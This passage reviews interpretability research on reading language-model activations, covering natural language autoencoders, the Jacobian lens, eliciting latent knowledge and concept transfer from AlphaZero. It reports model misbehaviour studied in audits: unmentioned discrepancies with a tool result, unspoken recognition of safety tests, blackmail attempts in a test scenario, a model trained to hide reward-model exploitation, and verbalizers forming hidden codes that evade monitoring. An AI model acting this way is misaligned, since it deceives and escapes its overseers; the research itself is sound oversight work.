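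The researchers withheld the pairs only from the formula. The word "scientists" had presumably appeared in every grammatical position in GPT-OSS-20b's training data. The result indicates that the model's code for familiar combinations is systematic, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can handle new ones. Earlier studies found that networks often fail on new combinations. For example, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject made frequent errors when it appeared as an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop orderly codes only for combinations it has encountered.

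### Roles that nobody proposed

These results all depend on people having guessed the roles. McCoy and colleagues used grammatical positions for the English sentences and the places of tokens in function and variable definitions for the programs. Like Hinton with his family trees, they knew which categories to look for. People also already describe these tasks with symbols, and a programmer could write a short program for each that always gets the right answer.

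They defend the choice as a way to separate what a network represents from how it represents it. If we already know what it represents, a good fit is evidence about how. They also grant that a good fit shows only that the information in the formula is sufficient. The network may use less of it, since roles that count from both ends can always imitate roles that count from one. To find out exactly what the network uses, they would have had to simplify the formula until any further cut harmed the result, which they didn't do. DISCOVER also can't determine which of several related ways of binding a network uses, because W can turn the tensor product into any of them.

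McCoy and colleagues tried six role schemes, including one based on alphabetical order, on the networks that learned to alphabetise letters. For one type of network, the best scheme reached only 87.1%. The researchers consider whether this network has only a rough version of the structure or a precise one with roles they didn't think of.

Telling these apart would require a program that proposes the roles itself. Soulos and the same three colleagues built one in 2020. It uses a second network that learns to assign a role to each element, and they applied it successfully to small networks that turn commands into sequences of actions. For the alphabetising network, a clear rise above 87.1% with learned roles would favour the second explanation, provided the formula also worked on unseen pairs. That test is needed because a program that creates its own roles could create a separate one for every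 case.

Researchers could then locate the roles by listing which letters receive each one, and could edit them, but the roles would have no names. Someone would have to work out what the letters in "role 7" share, with the same difficulties as labelling a neuron from its strongest examples. A real language task would be harder for the program, because DISCOVER also assumes that the fillers are known and that each is either present or absent. McCoy and colleagues point out that tensor products can also blend fillers and roles in different proportions, and that most ordinary language is only partly systematic. An idiom such as "kick the bucket" has a verb and an object, but a model needs more than those two filler-role pairs to understand it.

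## Can a network's activations be translated into ordinary language?

McCoy and colleagues could replace a language model's vectors with a formula because they knew the words of each sentence and had guessed the roles. Someone investigating why a model behaved strangely usually has no such guess. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two methods for this situation. The natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models, one of which learns to describe activation vectors in English. The Jacobian lens is a calculation that ranks words by how much an activation raises the model's chance of writing them, now or later.

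### A round trip through English

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activation vectors from a code of a few dictionary entries, and people then have to label those entries. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used English text as the code instead.

They start with three copies of the same language model. One copy, the target model, stays as it is and reads some text. A program takes its activation vector h at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through. A second copy, the verbalizer, gets an instruction to describe a vector, with h inserted where the numbers for one word would normally go. It writes four or five short passages. The third copy, the reconstructor, gets only those passages and produces a new vector ĥ. Training reduces the squared difference between the two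 vectors:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns from this error by back-propagation. The verbalizer chooses words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts, so it learns by reinforcement instead, with a higher reward the closer ĥ is to h.

The two models are like the sender and receiver in a signalling game, and the reward doesn't require their messages to be true or even in English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and listed the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activation vectors, and the reconstructor learned to produce the vectors from the summaries. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's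 writing close to this starting style.

The researchers measure success by the share of the variation in activations that survives the round trip:

share = 1 − (average error of ĥ) / (average error of always guessing the mean vector)

After the warm start, the share was typically 0.3 to 0.4. Each doubling of the number of training steps then added roughly the same amount, and the share reached 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions also became more useful. On five tests with known answers, such as working out a user's occupation from the context, scores rose during training for all three target models (Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6). Some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

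### Audits of Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer over five such conversations and counted the languages mentioned in the descriptions. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model began to write, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. In one conversation, they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. This is the most convincing of the audit results, because the descriptions led to a fact outside the network that anyone with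 the data could check.

In another case, a user asked for a sum whose answer is 491 and told the model to use a calculation tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and used that answer. Attribution graphs, which trace how features in earlier layers affect later ones, showed the same thing. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had detected the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

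The researchers also used the method to look for signs that the model recognised a safety test without writing so. They took 50 tokens from each transcript, and an AI grader checked whether any of the descriptions mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a description in 16% of the transcripts from a test of destructive behavior in coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected anything. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users. The rate fell when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards thinking of a test and fell when they steered it away.

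Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some state inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But they point out that a state tracking artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have changed in the same way, so these results can't show that the state is a belief about being tested. The measure also missed cases in a scenario where the model had a chance to blackmail an engineer. The model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions mentioned one, and even the descriptions of tokens next to these written suspicions didn't mention them.

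In the last audit, the researchers used a version of Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit flaws in reward models (the programs that score a model's answers in training) and to hide this. An AI auditor found this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder, compared with under 3% without it. The autoencoder had to be trained on the right layer, since the output of one trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

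The verbalizer in this experiment began as a copy of the altered model, so it may have described the motive from its own weights when an activation gave it a hint, instead of finding the motive in the activation. This doesn't matter to an auditor, but it matters to anyone asking whether the text is a translation. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, report a result that is less open to this doubt. They took models that had learned to keep a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's, and gave the difference to a verbalizer. For most of the models, the text included the secret word. Further training improved the results on altered models that the verbalizer had not trained on, and for these the word is much more likely to have come from the activations.

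### Invented details

The descriptions also contain false claims. For a rhyme about a carrot, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the rhyme. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that isn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims about a text's theme were right more often than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and check important findings by other means.

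The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the rebuilding got much better, so the rebuilding score is not a reliable measure of truth. On average, deleting a true claim from a description damaged the rebuilt vector more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking single claims.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on an autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. Dingeto replaced each of 1,517 specific claims with a false alternative and measured whether the rebuilt vector got worse. It did for only about 2% of the claims. This is a lower limit because the method is insensitive. In a control with a topic known to be in the activation, it recovered the topic only 28% of the time. The rebuilding still worked after paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to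 depend on the general subject of the text.

Dingeto also found that most of the missing details were not in the activation. A probe recovered specific facts about a third as well as it recovered the subject. This may explain many of the invented details, because the verbalizer learned in the warm start to write summaries full of specifics and still writes them when the vector contains only the theme.

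Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, try to reduce such errors by using two models. One reconstructs the source text from the activation, and the other answers questions about the reconstructed text without seeing the activation. A person can read the reconstructed text to see what the answers are based on. This approach outperformed the best competing method by up to 17.1 percentage points at recovering the gist and up to 9.3 at recovering details. However, it recovers the text the model read, which an auditor normally already has.

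### The words a model is ready to write

A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it over every token of a long transcript is impractical. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer and no second model whose output could contain fabrications. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built it by working out how a small change in an activation would affect what the model writes.

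A change to the vector h at one token passes through the remaining layers and alters the last layer's vectors at that token and at later ones. Back-propagation gives the size of this effect for every entry. Gurnee and colleagues computed it on 1,000 passages of text and took the average over all of them:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all positions t′ at or after t

Rescaling Jh and applying U, the weights that turn the model's final vector into token scores, gives a score for each word in the vocabulary:

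scores = U · norm(J h)

Apart from the rescaling, each word's score measures h along a direction whose entries are the average effects of the corresponding entries of h on that word's later score. A researcher sorts the vocabulary by score and reads the top words.

The averaging matters because an activation can make different words more likely in different contexts. A representation of France makes "Paris" more likely after a question about capitals and "French" more likely after one about languages. Averaging over many passages partly cancels these effects and leaves something closer to a general tendency to mention France.

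There are more of these directions than entries in the activation vector, so adding up enough of them could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that one can build by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at a token beyond what chance would produce. Together they account for at most 10% of the activation's variance.

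### Swapping, injecting and removing concepts

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was high on the list of words read from the model's activations. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the activations, changing nothing else, the model answered "Rugby".

The same operation works on words that the model never writes. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. "Spider" appeared in the list at middle layers, and when the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network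 than swapping the answers did, so the model seems to use the animal before it has the number. This is evidence against the trivial explanation that the "spider" direction already contained a little of "8".

The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. When they injected the concept "lightning" by adding its direction to the activations for the user's message, the model reported lightning. It didn't write the word earlier in its reply, so the direction made the concept available to report and did not simply force the word out. This also worked in most trials with other concepts.

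These tests might succeed with any direction that represents the concept. The researchers therefore derived another vector for each concept by averaging activations, and split it into its J-space part and the rest. For the concepts in the naming test, the J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five when it names its choice | Answer to a two-step question changes to match |
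|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the measured vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held at its normal values | 0% | 6% |

The small part produced nearly all of the effect. The rest had a modest effect, which disappeared almost entirely when the researchers kept the rest from changing the J-space in later layers.

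Finally, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. The model did about as well as before at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage, but much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the steps it could no longer hold internally.

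In the blackmail scenario, the researchers removed only words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. The words were therefore part of why the model behaved well, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

### The other nine tenths

Models do much of their processing without the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was in the list. After the researchers swapped it for "French", the model answered that the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Models also track the number of characters in a line so they can break it in the right place, but no number appeared in the list while the model was doing this. When the researchers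 asked for the count, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer but not where the model broke its lines.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space holds what the model can report and reason with flexibly, while a much larger volume of processing happens automatically outside it. When they compared the J-space with the entries of a sparse autoencoder, the entries outside it were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. But they don't consider monitoring the J-space sufficient for safety, because a bad behavior could become automatic with practice and then might never show up there.

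They also doubt that the lens finds everything that belongs there. It covers only concepts with a one-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are connected, which is the binding problem again. In the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether the lens fails there or there is nothing to find. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to longer phrases by deriving a direction from each candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation.

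*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and Liu, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions along which a small change grows strongly and consistently as it passes through the network. A concept whose effect is brief or varies with the context could rank low even if it is important to the model. The boundary of the J-space therefore depends partly on what the lens is good at detecting.

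Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the results with their research on which mental processes people can report. They agree that information for routine tasks, such as the character count, stays outside the J-space unless a task calls for it. They are cautious about what is inside because people often make up explanations of their own behavior, and because earlier work at Anthropic found that a model's account of how it adds two numbers has little to do with how it actually adds them. They suspect that the J-space has the same weakness, although they say this needs more evidence. A model may use a concept that it can report, but its explanation of how it uses the concept can still be wrong.

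The J-space also shows that the rebuilding score can be a poor measure of a description's content. If the concepts that a model reasons with take up less than a tenth of an activation's variance, a description could preserve 70% of the variance and omit all of them.

### Direct translator or human simulator

A deeper problem is that a translator might learn to give readers the explanations they expect. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), years before either method existed. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that picks the actions whose predictions look best. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the pictures look good whatever really happens. The model may need to represent this tampering to predict the pictures correctly, but nobody can see it in the pictures. In their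 main example, the cameras guard a diamond, and people want to know whether it is still there.

To find out what the model represents, people could train a reporter, a second network that reads the model's activations and answers questions in English. They would have to train it on cases where they know the answer. *Prizes for ELK proposals* distinguishes two reporters that could result. A direct translator maps the model's own variables onto human concepts, so it reports that the diamond is gone if that is what the model represents. A human simulator works out what the cameras show and then answers as a person watching them would. The two give the same answers in every training case, because people supplied those answers. They differ only when the cameras fool people, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Training therefore can't favour the direct translator,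 and it may favour the human simulator if imitating a person takes less computation.

Activation oracles are close to this setup. They are language models trained to answer questions about activations, using cases where researchers know the answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that slightly rewording a question changed their own oracles' scores by about 10%, and that the oracles sometimes invented confident explanations based on a hint in the question.

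The Jacobian lens doesn't require training a reporter, so nothing rewards it for sounding plausible. It can also reveal things the model leaves out of its answers. An auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model's reply ignored them, but "fake", "injection" and "fraud" were high on the lens's list. If the model represented the tampering with the cameras in an automatic process, or in a form with no one-word name, the lens could miss it.

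### What accurate rebuilding can prove

Unlike a reporter trained on questions, a natural language autoencoder has the advantage of needing no human answers, because its reward depends on how accurately the activation can be rebuilt from the description. If the activation represents both the picture of a diamond and the tampering, a description that mentions only the picture omits part of the vector, and the rebuilt activation is less accurate.

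The warm start removes some of this advantage because it trains the verbalizer to write what Claude Opus 4.5 considered plausible after reading the same text, which is close to deliberately training a human simulator. The penalty then keeps the verbalizer near that style. Anything later training adds has to come from the reconstruction reward, which doesn't distinguish a true description from a false one that the reconstructor can decode.

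The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend heavily on the model's internal state, because a human simulator seems to need only the pictures. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed to choose among the many stories that fit the pictures. Its answers depend heavily on the state but don't translate it.

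Such a reporter could also pass the rebuilding test. If it gave each activation its own plausible story, and the reconstructor had learned which story belongs to which activation, the rebuilt vectors would be accurate even if every story were false. Šekrst and Geld make the more general point that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation without describing it correctly.

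Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 40 conversations, the reconstructor turned the right description and eight descriptions of other conversations into vectors. The right description's vector was closer to the real activation in all 320 comparisons. Another model then rewrote the right descriptions to make one claim false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original's vector was closer than the altered one's only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. A human reader would probably do no better, since the test had access to the real activation, which a reader never sees, and used the reconstructor that was trained with the verbalizer.

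Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true, which weakens the result. Verbalizers invent details, so in some pairs both versions were probably false, and a score near chance on those pairs doesn't show whether the method can recognise the truth. The test also covers only claims about the conversation, which a reader could check without the autoencoder. No one can yet test claims about the model's intentions this way.

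Editing the descriptions gives some evidence of a different kind. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then finished the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often, although the edit contained no number.

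These experiments show that the reconstructor can turn English into vectors that affect the model as the words suggest. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer's original text was right, since adding a "penalty" vector might work like adding a sentence to the prompt. Šekrst and Geld interpret the second experiment this way.

### A code that only looks like English

The two models could also develop a private code. A verbalizer that chooses between two synonyms at 20 places in a description can send over a million different messages, all of which mean the same thing to a person.

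Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. These changes would make the rebuilding much worse if the wording carried hidden information, but they made it only slightly worse, and the effect didn't grow over training. Denamganaï obtained a similar result on the Qwen autoencoder, where rewording a description worsened the rebuilding only 2.1% as much as substituting a description of another conversation would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think the text would probably degenerate into a code with enough training.

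Rewording can reveal a code in the choice or order of words, but it doesn't change the claims. Dingeto built small artificial worlds in which the true content of every activation was known, and trained autoencoders on them in the standard way. In all five runs, the two models came to use false claims as signals, which the reconstructor relied on to rebuild the vector, much as a spy might use "the weather is fine" to mean that a package has arrived. A paraphrase or a French translation would preserve both the false claim and the code.

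Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbalizer. Depending on the run, the original reconstructor relied on 53% to 89% of the coded claims, and the new one on 8% to 23%. The new one still relied on true claims. Making the same replacement in an autoencoder for a large model would be a better test than paraphrasing, but only if the new reconstructor learned what descriptions mean from another source, because one trained on the same verbalizer's output could learn the same code.

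Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the rebuilding depended on didn't remove the problem. Training the target model to keep chosen facts in a form that a simple probe could read did work in the artificial worlds. New verbalizers then stated these facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, a probe could read the chosen facts reliably, but only 44% to 46% of a new verbalizer's claims about them were true. The probe can then catch false claims about those facts. But someone has to choose the facts before training, and in the example of Christiano and colleagues, nobody knows that the cameras need checking.

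## Can people learn concepts that a machine formed first?

It is hard to check a description of an activation when nobody knows the right description. In chess, researchers can test people's moves instead. The best chess programs are stronger than any person, so they may rely on ideas that people lack. A player who has learned one of these ideas from examples should find better moves in new positions, even if nobody can put the idea into words.

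### Human concepts in a self-taught player

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, without using any human games. Its neural network takes a position, gives a probability for each possible move and estimates who will win. A search program then tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network had formed concepts that chess players would recognise. They expressed each concept as a formula that gives a number for any position, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and took some of the formulas from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. They trained linear probes, on up to 100,000 positions per concept, to predict these numbers from the activations in each of the network's 20 layers. Many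 concepts were much easier to read from the trained network than from the raw board or from the network before training. During training, the piece values implied by the network's estimates of who would win also became close to those beginners learn.

Accuracy usually rose over the first ten layers or so and then levelled off or fell. McGrath and colleagues also broke the later layers' activations into recurring patterns, most of which they could not explain. They ended their paper, first circulated in 2021, by asking whether people could learn something new from the network.

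### Extracting ideas that human games lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, took up that question in work they had released as a preprint in 2023. They assumed that AlphaZero prefers one plan to another because of some concept, and that the concept is a direction in activation space. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, the search program supplies a preferred sequence of moves and some worse ones. An optimisation program then looks for a vector v that gives a higher reading on the preferred sequence at every step t:

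minimise ‖v‖₁, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activation vectors after t moves of the preferred sequence and the worse one. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. Because v = 0 satisfies the inequality as written, the calculation needs another condition, such as a minimum gap. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

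This method doesn't require anyone to name a concept, but many of the vectors it produces either represent ideas that people already have or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore filtered the vectors twice.

The first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that chose the finished network's move in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify the concept. The researchers trained it to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. Fifty passes through a small set of examples could improve a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play would have.

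The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through the network. In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games, although the boards themselves were about equally varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the k main directions in each set:

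novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. This is a reasonable test of whether a concept appears in human games, but a weaker test of whether people have the concept, because a grandmaster may know an idea and seldom get the chance to play it.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. For each concept, a player solved four puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then attempted about four new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players never saw a name or description of any concept.

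| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One concept combined two ideas that players already knew, provoking weaknesses and sacrificing the queen. In a puzzle from before the teaching, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero instead moves the bishop two squares further, provoking Black into pushing a pawn, and then brings it back to the square the grandmaster chose. This seems to waste a move, but the pushed pawn weakens Black's king, and several moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The combination surprised the grandmaster, who solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the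 teaching and two of four afterwards.

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 extra puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three times its standard error, not seven times, which leaves a small but not negligible chance that the improvement was luck.

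A larger problem is that the experiment with grandmasters, unlike the one with the student network, had no control. Schut and colleagues describe no players who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. They acknowledge that the puzzles may have primed the players to look for strange moves, though they argue that players at this level look for such moves anyway. There were also few puzzles, and their order was random, so the later ones may have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

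*Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that few researchers have tried to teach people what game-playing programs know. The design in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) would remove some doubts about such experiments. It uses three versions of a set of 30 puzzles. Each puzzle comes with no advice in one version, a strategy written by a person in another, and a strategy written by a language model in the third, so differences in difficulty between puzzles cancel out.

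### Foreign concepts or weak probes

Schut and colleagues looked for new ideas in AlphaZero's last layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the deep layers of another chess network are foreign to people in general. Their network is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 270 million parameters and 18 layers. It plays at grandmaster level without search.

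Lomasov and colleagues used chess positions that experts had sorted by strategic theme, such as control of the centre or a knight outpost (a secure square deep in the opponent's territory). They trained three kinds of probe to recognise six of these themes from the activations in layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. Accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers but fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15; guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the network becomes less human-like in the layers that matter most for choosing a move.

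They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row and so makes memorised openings useless. Experts chose and labelled 240 positions. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on Chess960 for every theme, which Lomasov and colleagues take as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. They describe the drop as 10–20%, but the falls in their table range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and only four of the 18 exceed ten. The best kind of probe still got 71% to 77% right, so much of what it had learned carried over. The network also plays far worse at Chess960, and that alone may make its activations on unfamiliar boards less orderly.

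A low score in the deep layers has at least three possible explanations, one of which is that the probes are weak. Two of them read the activations at a single token, while the third reads all 79. The third could match one of the others exactly by ignoring the extra tokens, yet on ordinary chess it scored 12 to 17 points below that probe. Its low scores must therefore come from the difficulty of training it, not from a lack of information, and the difficulty is probably due to a shortage of examples. The whole suite has 1,500 expert positions, and each token has 1,024 activations. McGrath and colleagues had at least 50,000 positions for every concept.

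Lomasov and colleagues also report no results for the raw board or an untrained network. Layer 2 is close to the raw board, so its high scores may reflect how easily a probe can recognise a theme from the pieces themselves.

The decline is probably not all due to the probes, because McGrath and colleagues found that some concepts became harder to read in late layers even with their large datasets. But a network may drop a concept from its late layers because it has already used it. The last layers have to produce a move, so information about the move may have replaced information about the position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found evidence of this in Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. They broke its computation into sparse features, much as a sparse autoencoder does with activations, and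 checked the features' labels with rules that a computer can apply to any board. In the deepest layer they list, one feature marks the square where the network's preferred move will land. When this feature was active on a square, the preferred move landed there 99% of the time. The feature is easy to name, but a probe trained to find knight outposts would not detect it.

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) also finds a link between skill and depth in Maia-3, a network that learned to play like human players of different strengths. When the researchers raised the skill setting without changing any weights, the network relied more on its deeper layers.

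The remaining explanation is that the deep layers contain concepts that people lack. Some layers may, but a probe for human concepts can't show this, because it can find only concepts its makers labelled. The study by Schut and colleagues is better evidence for new concepts, because their method looks for them directly.

### A new word for a concept in the data

The grandmasters learned from examples, and nobody tried to put the concepts into words for them. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) instead add a new word to a language model's vocabulary, train the word to stand for whatever a set of examples has in common, and ask the model what it means.

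A language model stores each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues gave the new word the embedding of an existing word with an unrelated meaning, then froze the rest of the model, so training could change only this one list, e. Each training example has a request x, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~ answer", with the new word in place of the mark. It also has an answer y⁺ that shows the concept and an ordinary answer y⁻:

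choose e to minimise the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

The loss L falls as y⁺ becomes more likely, both in itself and compared with y⁻. For most of the experiments they used Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and 2,100 examples per concept. They chose simple concepts, such as flattery or answering in one sentence, so that they would know what a correct definition looked like. To see how well a word worked, they measured how much of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples it closed:

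share closed = (score − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the one-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing the answers down to about two sentences.

To get a definition, the researchers asked Gemma 12 questions about the word, and a stronger model condensed Gemma's answers into a single instruction. They then tested the definition by substituting it for the new word in the request, a method they call plug-in evaluation. They tested single words that Gemma offered as synonyms in the same way.

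| Concept in the examples | New word | English definition | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The definitions did nearly as well as the words, although Gemma had never been given a description of any of these concepts. The definition for flattery, an instruction to open with a warm compliment on the user's intelligence, worked as well as the training examples.

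The clearest failure is the word for answers full of "like". The word itself worked perfectly, but its definition described a "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward tone" and closed only 32% of the gap. Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Hewitt and colleagues had started this word from the embedding of "single", so Gemma seems to have defined the starting point rather than what training added. Similarly, the short-answer word had started as "accurate", and its synonyms include "exact" and "precise".

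The plug-in test can also mislead. The definition of the wrong-answer word scored 127%, higher than the examples it came from. The examples were fluent answers containing errors, but the definition calls for random words, broken sentences and misspellings. Such answers are certainly wrong, so they score high for wrongness, but a person who read the definition would have the wrong idea of the examples. The test shows that a definition moves the measured quantity in the right direction, but it can't show that the definition describes the concept.

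A word can also have a meaning for models that it doesn't have for people. In an early trial, Gemma listed "lack" among the synonyms of a new word for one-sentence answers, and explained that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", which is false. Yet asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because it affects the models much as the new word does but doesn't have that meaning for people. Hewitt accepts in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that nobody yet knows under what conditions a model can describe such a word correctly.

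A trained word may also depend on the phrasing it was trained in, which would make it less like an ordinary word. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that Hewitt and colleagues trained their words only in requests of the form "Give me a … answer", and it uses a range of question forms instead. When Hewitt and colleagues reworded the requests for five of the concepts, the share of the gap that the words closed fell from 101% to 75%. Training on several phrasings raised it to 96%.

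People can already name all seven concepts, and a trained word adds little for these. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained words for short answers and for answers suited to children in another small model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, the trained word closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for plain English instructions. For answers suited to children, the figures were 69.2% and 85.7%.

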